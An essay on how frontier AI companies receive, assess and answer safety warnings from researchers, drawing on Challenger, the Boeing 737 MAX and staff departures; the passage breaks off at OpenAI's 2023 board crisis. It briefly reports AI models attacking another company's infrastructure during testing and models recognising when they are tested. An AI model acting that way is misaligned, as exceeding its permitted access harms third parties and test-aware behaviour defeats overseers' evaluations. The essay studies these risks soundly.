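# How AI developers respond to safety warnings from former researchers

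## Who warns AI developers, and what heeding a warning means

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training large AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on the social platform X that he had quit Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The next day Coxon told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would. Anthropic therefore faced a very public accusation from someone with recent inside knowledge, mostly about what the company might do in the future.

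Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their current and former employees have been issuing safety warnings for years. A safety warning is a statement to the company, an authority or the public that a company's models or practices create a risk of serious harm. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from these companies since 2023. If a whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger through a channel recognised by law or company policy, not everyone who issues a warning is one. Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, but Coxon gave the warning in a thread on X, which hardly counts as such a channel.

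What a company should do with a warning depends a good deal on who sent it and on what exactly it claims.

### Who is speaking

Current staff know the most. They can see which tests ran last week, which alarms somebody switched off and who objected at the launch meeting, and they will still be there next month to see whether anything changed. They can also point colleagues to the records, though taking those records outside the company may breach a confidentiality agreement. But they could lose their jobs and often unvested shares. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, lists demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison among the consequences whistleblowers face. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that legal protection is generally stronger for public-sector employees than for private ones. This puts AI staff at a disadvantage, since private companies build most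 of the models.

Former insiders have first-hand knowledge only of their time at a company, and how much they have varies enormously. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. David Robinson, who also resigned in 2026, had spent more than three years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the company's rules on dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Financial Express. Robinson can describe how OpenAI made decisions across a dozen releases, which Coxon cannot do for Anthropic. Neither can open the logs any more, so both depend on colleagues or the company to confirm their accounts.

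People who leave have no manager to fear, but money still complicates their position. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and he told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI and might profit from damage to Anthropic, but that seems an unlikely motive because he attacked both companies at once.

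Outsiders (academics, security researchers, independent evaluators, customers) see only the released product and what the company publishes. They have no first-hand knowledge of unreleased models or of how managers weighed the risks. But other people can check their claims. If an outside researcher finds an input that makes a public model misbehave, anyone with access to the model can try it. Outsiders have no salary at the company to lose, although evaluators who rely on the company for access can lose that access.

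Contractors fall somewhere between staff and outsiders. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), an international guideline on running reporting channels, counts contractors, consultants and suppliers as possible whistleblowers, along with former staff and people who previously held any of those roles. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that developers may need additional channels and legal arrangements to protect contractors and third parties.

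### What the warning claims

A claim about a specific defect is the easiest to settle. If an engineer says that nobody monitors a certain set of tests, a person with access to the logs and the staff rota can probably find out within days whether that is true. The claim is about conditions when the engineer made it, so a later fix doesn't make it wrong. Outsiders, however, find such a claim almost impossible to check, and until somebody neutral gets access, the argument tends to be about whom to believe.

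To confirm that a company broke a commitment, an assessor needs the promise as it was worded at the time and a record of what the company then did. Many of the relevant promises are in safety frameworks, the rules that developers publish on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards, and who decides. Some promises are hard to check because they are vague, and almost any conduct is compatible with a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. A company can also rewrite a rule before acting so that it doesn't technically break it, so the assessor has to ask for earlier versions as well. Anthropic's statement, which Huamani quotes, that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" is a vague commitment. A critic could accuse the company of breaking it, and it is hard to say which document would settle the dispute.

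Another kind of warning is the general forecast that AI could kill everyone, which developers can't confirm by checking logs. Financial Express reports that Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals), puts it above 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports Hubinger's figure alongside a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical answer was 5%. The three figures are answers to slightly different questions, but they still show a roughly tenfold spread among people who know the field.

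Unless the catastrophe happens, evidence can only bear on the steps towards it, such as whether models recognise when they are being tested, whether they break out of test environments, and whether anyone has a method that reliably controls them. Coxon's warning included checkable claims of this kind along with the forecast. He told Axios that models knowing about their tests had become "just a daily fact" of the work, and a developer can measure how often that happens. It would be a mistake to dismiss the measurable claims because they come with a forecast about the end of the world, or to treat the forecast as proven because those claims check out.

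A forecast can count as a proper report. ISO defines wrongdoing as acts or omissions that can cause harm, and its definition covers risks to public safety and future harm. The whistleblower must also have a reasonable belief, which means that it is based on their own observation, experience or information and that someone else in the same position would share it. The warning "Under this pressure we will skip steps in oversight" can meet that standard. "AI could kill us all by 2030" does not identify an act or omission, so a reporting office would have to ask the sender what the company is doing, or failing to do, that makes that outcome more likely.

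### The four steps of heeding

Heeding a warning means receiving it, assessing it on its merits, replying with reasons, and acting if the assessment shows a need to. A company can do this without agreeing with the warning. For example, it might investigate a complaint about its monitoring, find the monitoring sound, show the complainant why, and carry on. A company that delays a launch to quiet press criticism, but never investigates the claim, has not heeded the warning.

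The steps adapt two existing procedures. ISO's 2021 guideline, which ISO says remained in force after a review in 2026, describes how to receive a report, assess it, address it and then conclude the case. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, describe a cycle in which a business assesses its effects on people, acts on the findings, tracks the results and communicates what it has done.

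*Receiving* a warning requires that it reach someone with the authority to change what it concerns, so a mailbox that no decision-maker reads doesn't count. The United Nations commentary on complaint procedures notes that a channel works only if people know about it, trust it and can use it, and lists fear of reprisal among the barriers.

*Assessing* begins with what ISO calls triage, a first sorting by likelihood and severity. An investigation follows, which ISO defines as systematic, independent and documented. Independence is the hardest of these requirements to meet in a company where the few people who understand a training run are usually the people running it. Principle 18 of the United Nations text allows for this difficulty by letting a business draw on internal expertise, independent external expertise or both.

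*Answering* is a separate step because a sender who gets no reasons cannot tell whether the warning was rejected or ignored. Under Principle 21, a business should be ready to explain how it deals with its effects on people, particularly when those affected or their representatives raise concerns. It should give enough information for others to judge whether its response is adequate, and if the risk is severe, it should report formally.

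*Acting* covers everything from changing a configuration to halting a training run, and sometimes the right action is to do nothing. Principle 20 adds a later check on whether the remedy worked, which companies find easy to skip.

Outsiders rarely see every step of a company's response to a warning. Receipt and assessment happen inside the company, and only an answer or an action may be visible to the public. Neither silence nor a public answer reliably shows whether the company investigated, or how thoroughly. A judgment of how a company handled a particular warning will therefore often have to mark receipt and assessment as "unknown."

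### Why a company would owe this to anyone

The best-known argument for a duty to look into doubts comes from Clifford's 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old emigrant ship to sea. Others had suggested to him that it might not be seaworthy, but an overhaul would have been expensive. He convinced himself that the ship was safe, and it sank with its passengers. In the passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2017), Clifford grants that the owner was sincere but holds him guilty because he had acquired his belief "by stifling his doubts". Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty, though "not found out", if the ship had arrived safely.

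A frontier developer resembles the shipowner in the two respects that matter here. It controls the hazard, since nobody else can change its training run or hold back its model. It also has the evidence, or can produce it far more easily than anyone outside. I think these two facts are the core of the case, because a person who sees a danger but can neither inspect it nor stop it can only take the warning to the developer, which can do both.

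Clifford's emigrants had at least boarded the ship, but the people AI endangers did not agree to be put at risk. In the summer of 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's models attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, which had not agreed to be a target. If the extinction forecasts are even partly right, everyone is at risk.

Current employees of AI developers often describe the same risk. Nolan reports that Hubinger publicly said Coxon was correct and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said in a personal capacity that concern rises with seniority. In the post quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon alleged that executives tone down their language for the press and voice their fear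 in private. These statements are not corporate positions, but a company that employs people with these views to run its safety teams can hardly call the same view eccentric when a former employee expresses it.

The Guiding Principles give the duty a more official basis. Under Principle 11, a business should avoid infringing human rights and should address the harms it is involved in. According to the commentary, this responsibility goes beyond complying with national law, though the commentary on Principle 12 notes that legal liability is a separate matter. The responsibility covers failures to act as well as actions. The business should look for risks to people, and a process that only protects the company from loss is not enough. Under Principle 24, a business that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. It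 is hard to think of a clearer example than human extinction. The UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) announced three papers that apply the framework to generative AI.

The Principles do not bind companies as a statute would, and they were written with communities living with the consequences of a business in mind, such as neighbours of a mine, more than engineers with doubts about a model. A researcher who warns of a threat to the public can fairly claim to raise a concern on behalf of those affected, but that claim goes beyond what the text says.

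Writers on whistleblowing have mostly studied the person who speaks up, asking whether doing so is disloyal, permissible, or more than duty demands, but their conclusions also have consequences for the recipient. Jones, in *Whistleblowing*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the usual conditions for going public, including a serious threat to the public and a supervisor who fails to act. Under these conditions, employees should report internally first unless they are reasonably certain that the company will do nothing. That advice makes sense only if somebody inside acts on the report. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes the philosopher Michael Davis, who derives the whistleblower's obligation from complicity in the wrongdoing, since most whistleblowers took part in the work they expose. If he is right, the company that assigned the work presumably has an even stronger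 obligation.

### Objections

Managers can reply that people who resign in protest are a biased sample, since contented employees stay and say nothing, and that what the leavers knew is going out of date. Both points are true and affect how much weight a warning deserves, but they don't settle whether to investigate it. The company can correct outdated information by saying what has changed since the person left. The people who remain are a biased sample too, because they hold shares and those who found the risk intolerable have left. A better test is whether people who stayed agree with the warning. In July 2026, more than 1,100 current employees of frontier developers by Fortune's count, and more than 1,300 by Nolan's, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow AI development. The letter makes it hard to attribute the general worry to disgruntled former employees, though it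 isn't evidence of a defect at any one company.

The complaint that extinction forecasts are unscientific, because nobody can verify or disprove them, is stronger. Financial Express attributes it to unnamed critics. I think they are right that a company is not obliged to shut down a project because of one researcher's number alone, when equally informed colleagues give a figure a fifth as large. The company can still ask which present practices the forecast is based on and investigate them. It can also publish its own estimate and say which observations would change it. An assurance that the next model is safe is no easier to test than a prediction that it is not, so a company that dismisses forecasts as untestable has to be modest about its own assurances.

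Confidentiality raises a different problem, since a full answer might reveal a security hole, a customer's data or a method that helps an attacker. The textbook chapter *Confidentiality and its limits* treats confidentiality as a *prima facie* duty, which a weightier one can override, and discusses threats that are credible, clear, serious and imminent. An unmonitored test of a dangerous model could meet all four conditions. A forecast for the end of the decade is harder to call clear or imminent, which is one reason forecasters who want to disclose documents have a weaker case than colleagues who report defects. Ronald Duska, in a collection that Oxford University Press summarises, argues that a company is not the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to. One need not go that far to expect an answer from the company. Principle 21 itself protects legitimate commercial confidentiality, and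 the sensible reading is that secrecy limits who can receive an answer. The company can still give its reasons to the sender, to the board, or to an outside assessor who has signed the same agreement as the staff.

The hardest objection is that somebody has to decide, even when informed people disagree. Hubinger shares much of Coxon's view of the danger and still works at Anthropic. By Coxon's own account, many of Hubinger's colleagues believe that a careful company must stay in front because its rivals would be worse. Whatever managers decide, some serious people will think them reckless or timid, and a rule that every warning stops the work would give a veto to the most worried employee. Heeding warnings does not require every warning to stop the work. It requires an honest inquiry and recorded reasons, which are more useful when people disagree. The United Nations commentary on Principle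 19 similarly states that the more complex the situation, the stronger the case for independent expert advice. A company can still carry out all four steps and be wrong, and no procedure can rule that out. Clifford's standard applies in that case too, because he judged the shipowner by how he had inquired into the ship's safety, not by whether the ship sank.

### What a warning is worth as evidence, and what silence is worth

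How much should a warning change the view of a manager who is not sure whom to believe? Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 5% of testing programmes have deficient monitoring. Staff warn in 40% of the programmes where monitoring is deficient and, through error or excess caution, in 5% of those where it is sound.

Among 2,000 such programmes, 100 would have deficient monitoring, and 40 of those would produce a warning. The other 1,900 would be sound but produce 95 mistaken warnings. Of the 135 warnings, 40 would be correct, so a manager who receives one should raise the estimated chance of a deficiency from 5% to about 30%. Of the 1,865 programmes without a warning, 60 would be deficient, so the chance falls to about 3.2% if no warning comes.

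Now let staff be afraid. They warn in only 10% of deficient cases and 1% of sound ones.

| | Staff speak freely | Staff are afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from 2,000 programmes | 135 | 29 |
| Correct warnings among them | 40 | 10 |
| Chance of a deficiency after a warning | about 30% | about 34% |
| Chance of a deficiency after silence | about 3.2% | about 4.6% |
| Deficient programmes that nobody reports | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

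Most warnings are wrong in both columns, but it can still be worth checking every one. If a warning has a 30% chance of being right and a check reliably finds the defect, the check is worth its cost whenever an undetected defect would do more than about three and a half times as much damage as the check costs. Monitoring on a dangerous model easily meets that condition. A manager who has seen several false alarms is right to think the next one is probably false too, but would be foolish to ignore it.

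When staff are frightened, hearing no complaints lowers the estimate only from 5% to 4.6%. Yet the situation looks better to the manager than before, because complaints have fallen by almost four-fifths. Managers at both companies can say "Nobody has raised this with us", but at the frightened company this is nearly useless as evidence, so a manager there has to run routine checks as if no one had been asked.

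How much a warning should raise the estimated chance that something is wrong depends on the ratio between the two warning rates. Staff who speak freely are eight times as likely to warn when something is wrong as when nothing is. A company learns little about its own monitoring from a general forecast, because a researcher who believes that AI may end humanity would probably say so at both a careful developer and a careless one, which puts the ratio near one. A second warning multiplies the effect only if the two people looked separately, so two engineers repeating what they heard at the same lunch count as one warning. Two independent warnings would raise the chance that something is wrong to about 77%.

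The frightened column is plausible. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) identifies several pressures on staff at AI companies to censor themselves: everyone gains from a launch or a rising valuation, confidentiality agreements leave people unsure what they may tell a reviewer, and people worry about the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's framework that refers employees to a policy for raising concerns but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation, meaning dismissal, lost equity, legal threats or other harm for speaking up. No published work has measured warning rates at any frontier developer, so the size of the effect is a guess.

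The remedies in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* include anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for people who report, and a plain explanation from management of what a confidentiality agreement does and does not cover. An anonymous survey reaches everyone, including people who would never have written to a hotline, so a reply of "no concerns" is somewhat informative.

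## Ignored warnings in older industries, 1986 to 2020

Engineers and factory managers in aerospace warned their employers about safety decades before anyone at an AI company did. Two of these cases ended in disasters and official inquiries, so the warnings and much of what management said in reply are on the public record.

### The launch of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. People had argued about those rings the night before the launch, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later questioned people on both sides.

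Thiokol's engineers had been worried for months. After a flight in April 1985, they found that one primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches of rubber, more than the worst case of 0.090 inches calculated with the existing model. On 31 July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer in the structures section, wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, that a similar failure in a more critical joint could cost lives. He asked for a dedicated team, and Lund announced one in August. By October, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, had written a report that began with the word "HELP!" and complained that other departments were obstructing the team.

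In December Thiokol asked Marshall to mark the O-ring problem as closed, though nobody had fixed it. The Presidential Commission asked Brian Russell, who had drafted the first version of the request, why he wanted the problem closed. "Because I was asked to do it," he said. Marshall's booster managers testified that they had rejected the request, but their tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch.

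On 27 January forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch next morning. Ebeling called the engineers together that afternoon, and in a first telephone conference Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or later. A second conference began at 8:45 pm, Florida time. The engineers explained that pressure at ignition forces the joint slightly open, and the ring has to follow the metal within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiff and responds slowly. In Thiokol's bench tests a ring at 100°F had kept contact with the metal, a ring at 75°F had lost it for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained it when the test ended after ten minutes. The coldest flight so far, at 53°F (12°C), had left jet-black grease between the rings, which meant that hot gas had got past the first one. Lund recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F.

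NASA officials attacked the data. One pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also shown soot behind an O-ring. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had much more soot, but he could not quantify the danger when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April.

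Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again, but both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and one of them, Joe Kilminster, read out a recommendation to launch. When NASA's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

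The managers reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. Neither reason answered the engineers' concern that a cold ring would not seal in time. The margin applied to a ring that had already sealed, and NASA had stated in its own list of critical parts since December 1982 that the second ring could not be relied on.

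Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason remembered an unemotional discussion of the facts. They may both be telling the truth, because requiring people who want to delay a launch to prove that it is unsafe can lead them to give in without an order.

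The dispute also never reached the officials who decided whether to launch. Around 11:30 pm Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the issue a matter for his own level, and one that he and Thiokol had settled. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

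There was better evidence in the flight records than anyone presented that night. The managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, and those were scattered between 53°F and 75°F with no visible pattern. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

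7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.0033,

or about 1 in 300. (One of the twenty warm flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them; without it the chance is about 1 in 250.) The figure flatters the engineers a little, because it tests a pattern that people noticed only afterwards. It would still have been ample reason to wait until the afternoon.

### Ed Pierson and the Boeing 737 MAX

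Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written for the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee by its Democratic staff, blames flawed design, poor management and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

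Ed Pierson, a former Navy squadron commander, was a senior manager at the Boeing factory in Renton, Washington, that built the 737 MAX. In June 2018 Boeing was raising output from 47 to 52 aircraft a month while 38 unfinished ones stood outside. In *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019), he told Congress that planned overtime had more than doubled and recorded quality problems had risen by over 30%. He wanted Boeing to stop the line until workers had caught up. He retired on 1 August 2018, earlier than he had planned, and resumed his warnings after the first crash.

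| Date | What Pierson did | What he got back |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2018 | Emailed Scott Campbell, general manager of the 737 programme: workers are exhausted and skipping procedures; stop the line | Next morning: quality comes before schedule, and staff should take time off. Nothing about stopping the line |
| 18 July 2018 | Met Campbell | A refusal to stop the line, and a promise to collect overtime figures and have engineers review quality |
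| 19 July 2018 | Emailed Campbell a record of the meeting | Next day: action is under way, with no measures named |
| After the Lion Air crash | Telephoned Boeing several times, asking for its staff on the investigation | No return call |
| 19 December 2018 | Wrote to Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive | A call from a company lawyer on 7 January 2019 |
| 21–22 January 2019 | Proposed to Boeing's lawyers a team to study factory data and interview workers | An assurance that all 737s in service had passed thorough inspections |
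| 7 February 2019 | Emailed the lawyers a detailed list of problems | 14 February: Boeing's data show no sign of hidden quality or safety defects |
| 19 February 2019 | Wrote to every member of the board | No reply before the second crash |
| 12 March 2019 | Wrote to the board again | No reply |

Pierson says that when he told Campbell the armed forces would halt an operation over smaller problems, Campbell answered, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Only Pierson's testimony supports the quotation. The House Committee attributes the call of 7 January to Padraic Fennelly, an assistant general counsel, while Pierson attributes it to Michael Luttig, the general counsel.

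Muilenburg told the Committee in October 2019 that Boeing had examined Pierson's concerns, added quality checks in the factory and reported back to him. Pierson's denial that Boeing ever reported back is too sweeping, because his own statement describes several calls with Boeing's lawyers and a written answer. But that answer gave him a conclusion without the analysis behind it, and neither man mentions a team like the one Pierson had proposed. Muilenburg conceded that Boeing did not slow production when Pierson first complained. Pierson also wrote to the board, whose oversight of safety a Delaware court later examined, but his letters seem to have produced nothing.

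Regulators were slow as well. The National Transportation Safety Board interviewed Pierson by telephone in June 2019 and then wrote that his concerns fell outside its role in the investigations. The FAA interviewed him only after members of Congress publicly pressed the agency's head.

The Committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash. He suspects faulty sensors or wiring from the factory, but by his own account mechanics had removed the Lion Air aircraft's original sensor before its last flight, so a defect in that part alone cannot explain the crash. He also counted 13 other MAXs with safety incidents early in their service. Together with the two that crashed, these were about 4% of all MAXs delivered, though he acknowledged that he could not compare the rate with other aircraft. People who say Pierson predicted the crashes claim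 more than the evidence supports. By the standard Clifford applied to the shipowner, Boeing should have investigated his report whether or not he was right.

Other warnings came closer to the cause. AP reported that a Boeing test pilot had raised alarms about the flight-control system in 2016. Engineers had also asked for a backup that calculates airspeed from other instruments, which might have helped the Lion Air pilots recognise a failed sensor. Managers rejected the backup because it cost too much and might have required airlines to train pilots in simulators. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the responding employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure. Asked about this at the hearing, Muilenburg stressed that 97% understood how to report such pressure, which does not show that Boeing had reduced it.

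### Research on speaking up and leaving

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, set out the standard theory of what an organisation loses when its critics leave. Hirschman distinguished two responses to decline, leaving ("exit") and complaining in order to change things ("voice"). The people who care most about quality usually notice a decline first. If leaving is easy, they also leave first, and the organisation loses the critics who would have pushed hardest for repairs. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which could stay bad because its most demanding customers switched to trucks. Loyalty keeps such critics inside for longer, and managers pay more attention to them if they believe the critics might still leave.

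Pierson's story partly fits Hirschman's explanation of why pressure inside an organisation falls when critics leave. Before he retired, he shared his emails with several colleagues, hoping they would follow up, but he knew of no result. Once outside, he spent weeks trying to get past the communications office. But he took his case to the board and to Congress only after he had left. Boisjoly and Thompson stayed, spoke up and lost anyway, which shows that managers can also ignore critics who remain.

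In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), the management scholar Ethan Burris used one field study and two experiments to examine how managers judge employees who speak up. Managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke in support of it, and they endorsed the challengers' ideas less. They also saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening, which accounted for much of the difference. The experiments are good evidence that the manner of speaking affects the rating, because the researcher controls what the employee says, but they are weaker evidence about a case like Thiokol's, where a major customer was on the call and the launch was the next morning.

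The best-known evidence on what happens when complaints go outside a company is about fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who first exposed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many of the frauds, and employees exposed more than either auditors or the securities regulator. Most of the employees whose names became public lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed. Employees came forward more often in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered. That suggests rewards matter, but the finding may not extend to safety warnings, because an unsafe procedure, unlike a fraud, may have no victim or financial loss until something goes wrong.

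*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, uses records from a company that runs reporting hotlines for other firms. Firms whose employees filed more internal reports later faced fewer significant lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. Managers are therefore probably wrong to treat a busy hotline as a sign of trouble. However, Stubben and Welch could not randomly assign firms to receive more reports. A well-run firm may both earn its employees' trust and break fewer laws, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody acted on the reports.

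### The problem of counting only disasters

The managers who compared only the damaged shuttle flights could not see the effect of temperature. Anyone who studies ignored warnings through accident inquiries also works with an incomplete set of cases. An inquiry opens after an accident, and its staff then search the files for people who predicted it, so they don't look for warnings about accidents that never happened.

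In the hypothetical example in the previous section, staff who spoke freely issued 135 warnings, of which 40 were correct. Suppose every testing programme with deficient monitoring ended in an accident, and each accident led to an inquiry. The inquiries would find 40 ignored warnings, all correct, and would not examine the 95 mistaken ones. A reader of the reports would conclude that staff are always right, although only about 30% of their warnings were correct.

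A safe outcome doesn't prove a warning wrong either. Between Boisjoly's memorandum of 31 July 1985 and the Challenger launch, five shuttle flights landed safely. A manager who judged him by those results would have counted five errors, although four of the flights returned with damaged O-rings. To count fairly, a researcher would follow every warning a company received in a given year and look for near misses as well as accidents. Challenger and the 737 MAX show in detail how a company can mishandle a warning, but not how often companies do so or how many warnings deserve to stop a launch.

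### What carries over to AI companies

The shift in the burden of proof applies most directly to AI. An AI developer with a release date can ask its safety staff to prove that a model is dangerous, or it can ask the product team to show that the model is safe enough. When evidence is thin, that choice may determine whether the model is released. AI companies also have layers of managers who can decide that a dispute is closed before the person who approves the release hears of it. Like Boeing, they have customers waiting and rivals close behind.

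Thiokol's engineers had a different kind of evidence from what AI developers have. They could examine a burnt O-ring, test another in a freezer, and compare two dozen flights of nearly the same design. A new AI model differs from the last one in ways that its makers don't fully understand, so a clean record is less reassuring and an old failure is harder to interpret. The difference is greatest for forecasts about machines far more capable than today's, because those machines have no operating record.

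Thiokol and Boeing also needed another organization's approval. Thiokol could recommend a launch, but NASA had to order it, and NASA's Hardy said he would not overrule a contractor who wanted to wait. Boeing needed the FAA's certificate before an airline could carry passengers on its planes. Both checks failed, but they gave people with warnings someone outside the company to appeal to. David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, has called for AI labs to be run like nuclear plants, which also answer to an outside authority. When an AI developer builds the model, judges its safety and sets the release date by itself, an employee who loses the argument inside has no such authority to appeal to.

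## Departures, exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2020 to 2024

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost an argument of this kind at the end of 2020. They had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the risks of ever larger language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that such models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding. Most of these claims were about harms already under way, and outsiders could check many of them.

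Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had reviewed it and what they objected to, and said that if Google refused she would agree on a leaving date. She also told colleagues on an internal mailing list to stop writing documents about diversity, saying that they changed nothing. On 2 December a vice president replied that Google accepted her resignation with immediate effect and that a manager should not have sent such a message to the list. Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

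Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff. He wrote that the paper had reached internal review a day before the deadline, although Google asked for two weeks, and that it left out relevant research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Several Google researchers replied that reviewers normally looked only for trade secrets. One of them, Nicolas Le Roux, wrote that nobody had ever judged the quality of his literature reviews. Dean may have been right about the missing research, but authors usually fix a missing citation by adding it, and Gebru said the managers would not discuss the criticisms with her.

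Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a program to search her old messages for examples of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts can be true, since an employee who collects evidence of mistreatment may well break a rule about copying files. Google also told staff it had finished reviewing Gebru's exit and would handle such departures differently, but it did not publish the findings.

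### Leaving to compete, and leaving to speak

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in the same month as Gebru and then founded Anthropic with several colleagues. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) describes Anthropic as founded by seven former OpenAI leaders. In a friendly announcement, OpenAI said that the group wanted to do more research and less product development, and did not mention any dispute about safety.

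Amodei has since said that he doubted whether OpenAI's leaders could be trusted to handle powerful AI well, and that building one's own company is more productive than arguing with someone else's vision. Fortune (2025) covered *The OpenAI Files*, a report on OpenAI's governance by two nonprofit watchdogs, along with criticism of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Amodei and his sister Daniela had reportedly voiced. There was also a struggle for control. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, said in a 2025 deposition that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have its co-founder Greg Brockman fired. Sutskever thought those conditions were unfair, though he admitted that he did not know them precisely.

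This is close to what Hirschman's theory predicts, since people who cared a great deal about safety could leave easily and did. OpenAI gained a rival and lost critics with enough standing to win some arguments.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, left Google in the spring of 2023 after ten years. He told *The New York Times* on 1 May that he feared a flood of false images and text, the loss of jobs and, eventually, machines more intelligent than people. The story could be read as saying that he had left to criticise Google, but Hinton said the same day that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked him and said that the company remained committed to a responsible approach and kept learning about emerging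 risks.

Google had no accusation to investigate, but it could have said whether its leaders shared Hinton's fears. Dean didn't say in his statement. Hinton was 75, famous and in no danger of losing his livelihood, yet he had still held back while Google employed him. A company's staff may therefore seem calmer than they are for reasons besides fear of punishment.

### Safety and candour in OpenAI's board crisis

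On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. The directors said he had hindered their oversight by not being consistently candid with them, but they gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who had voted against him, lost their seats, as did Sutskever.

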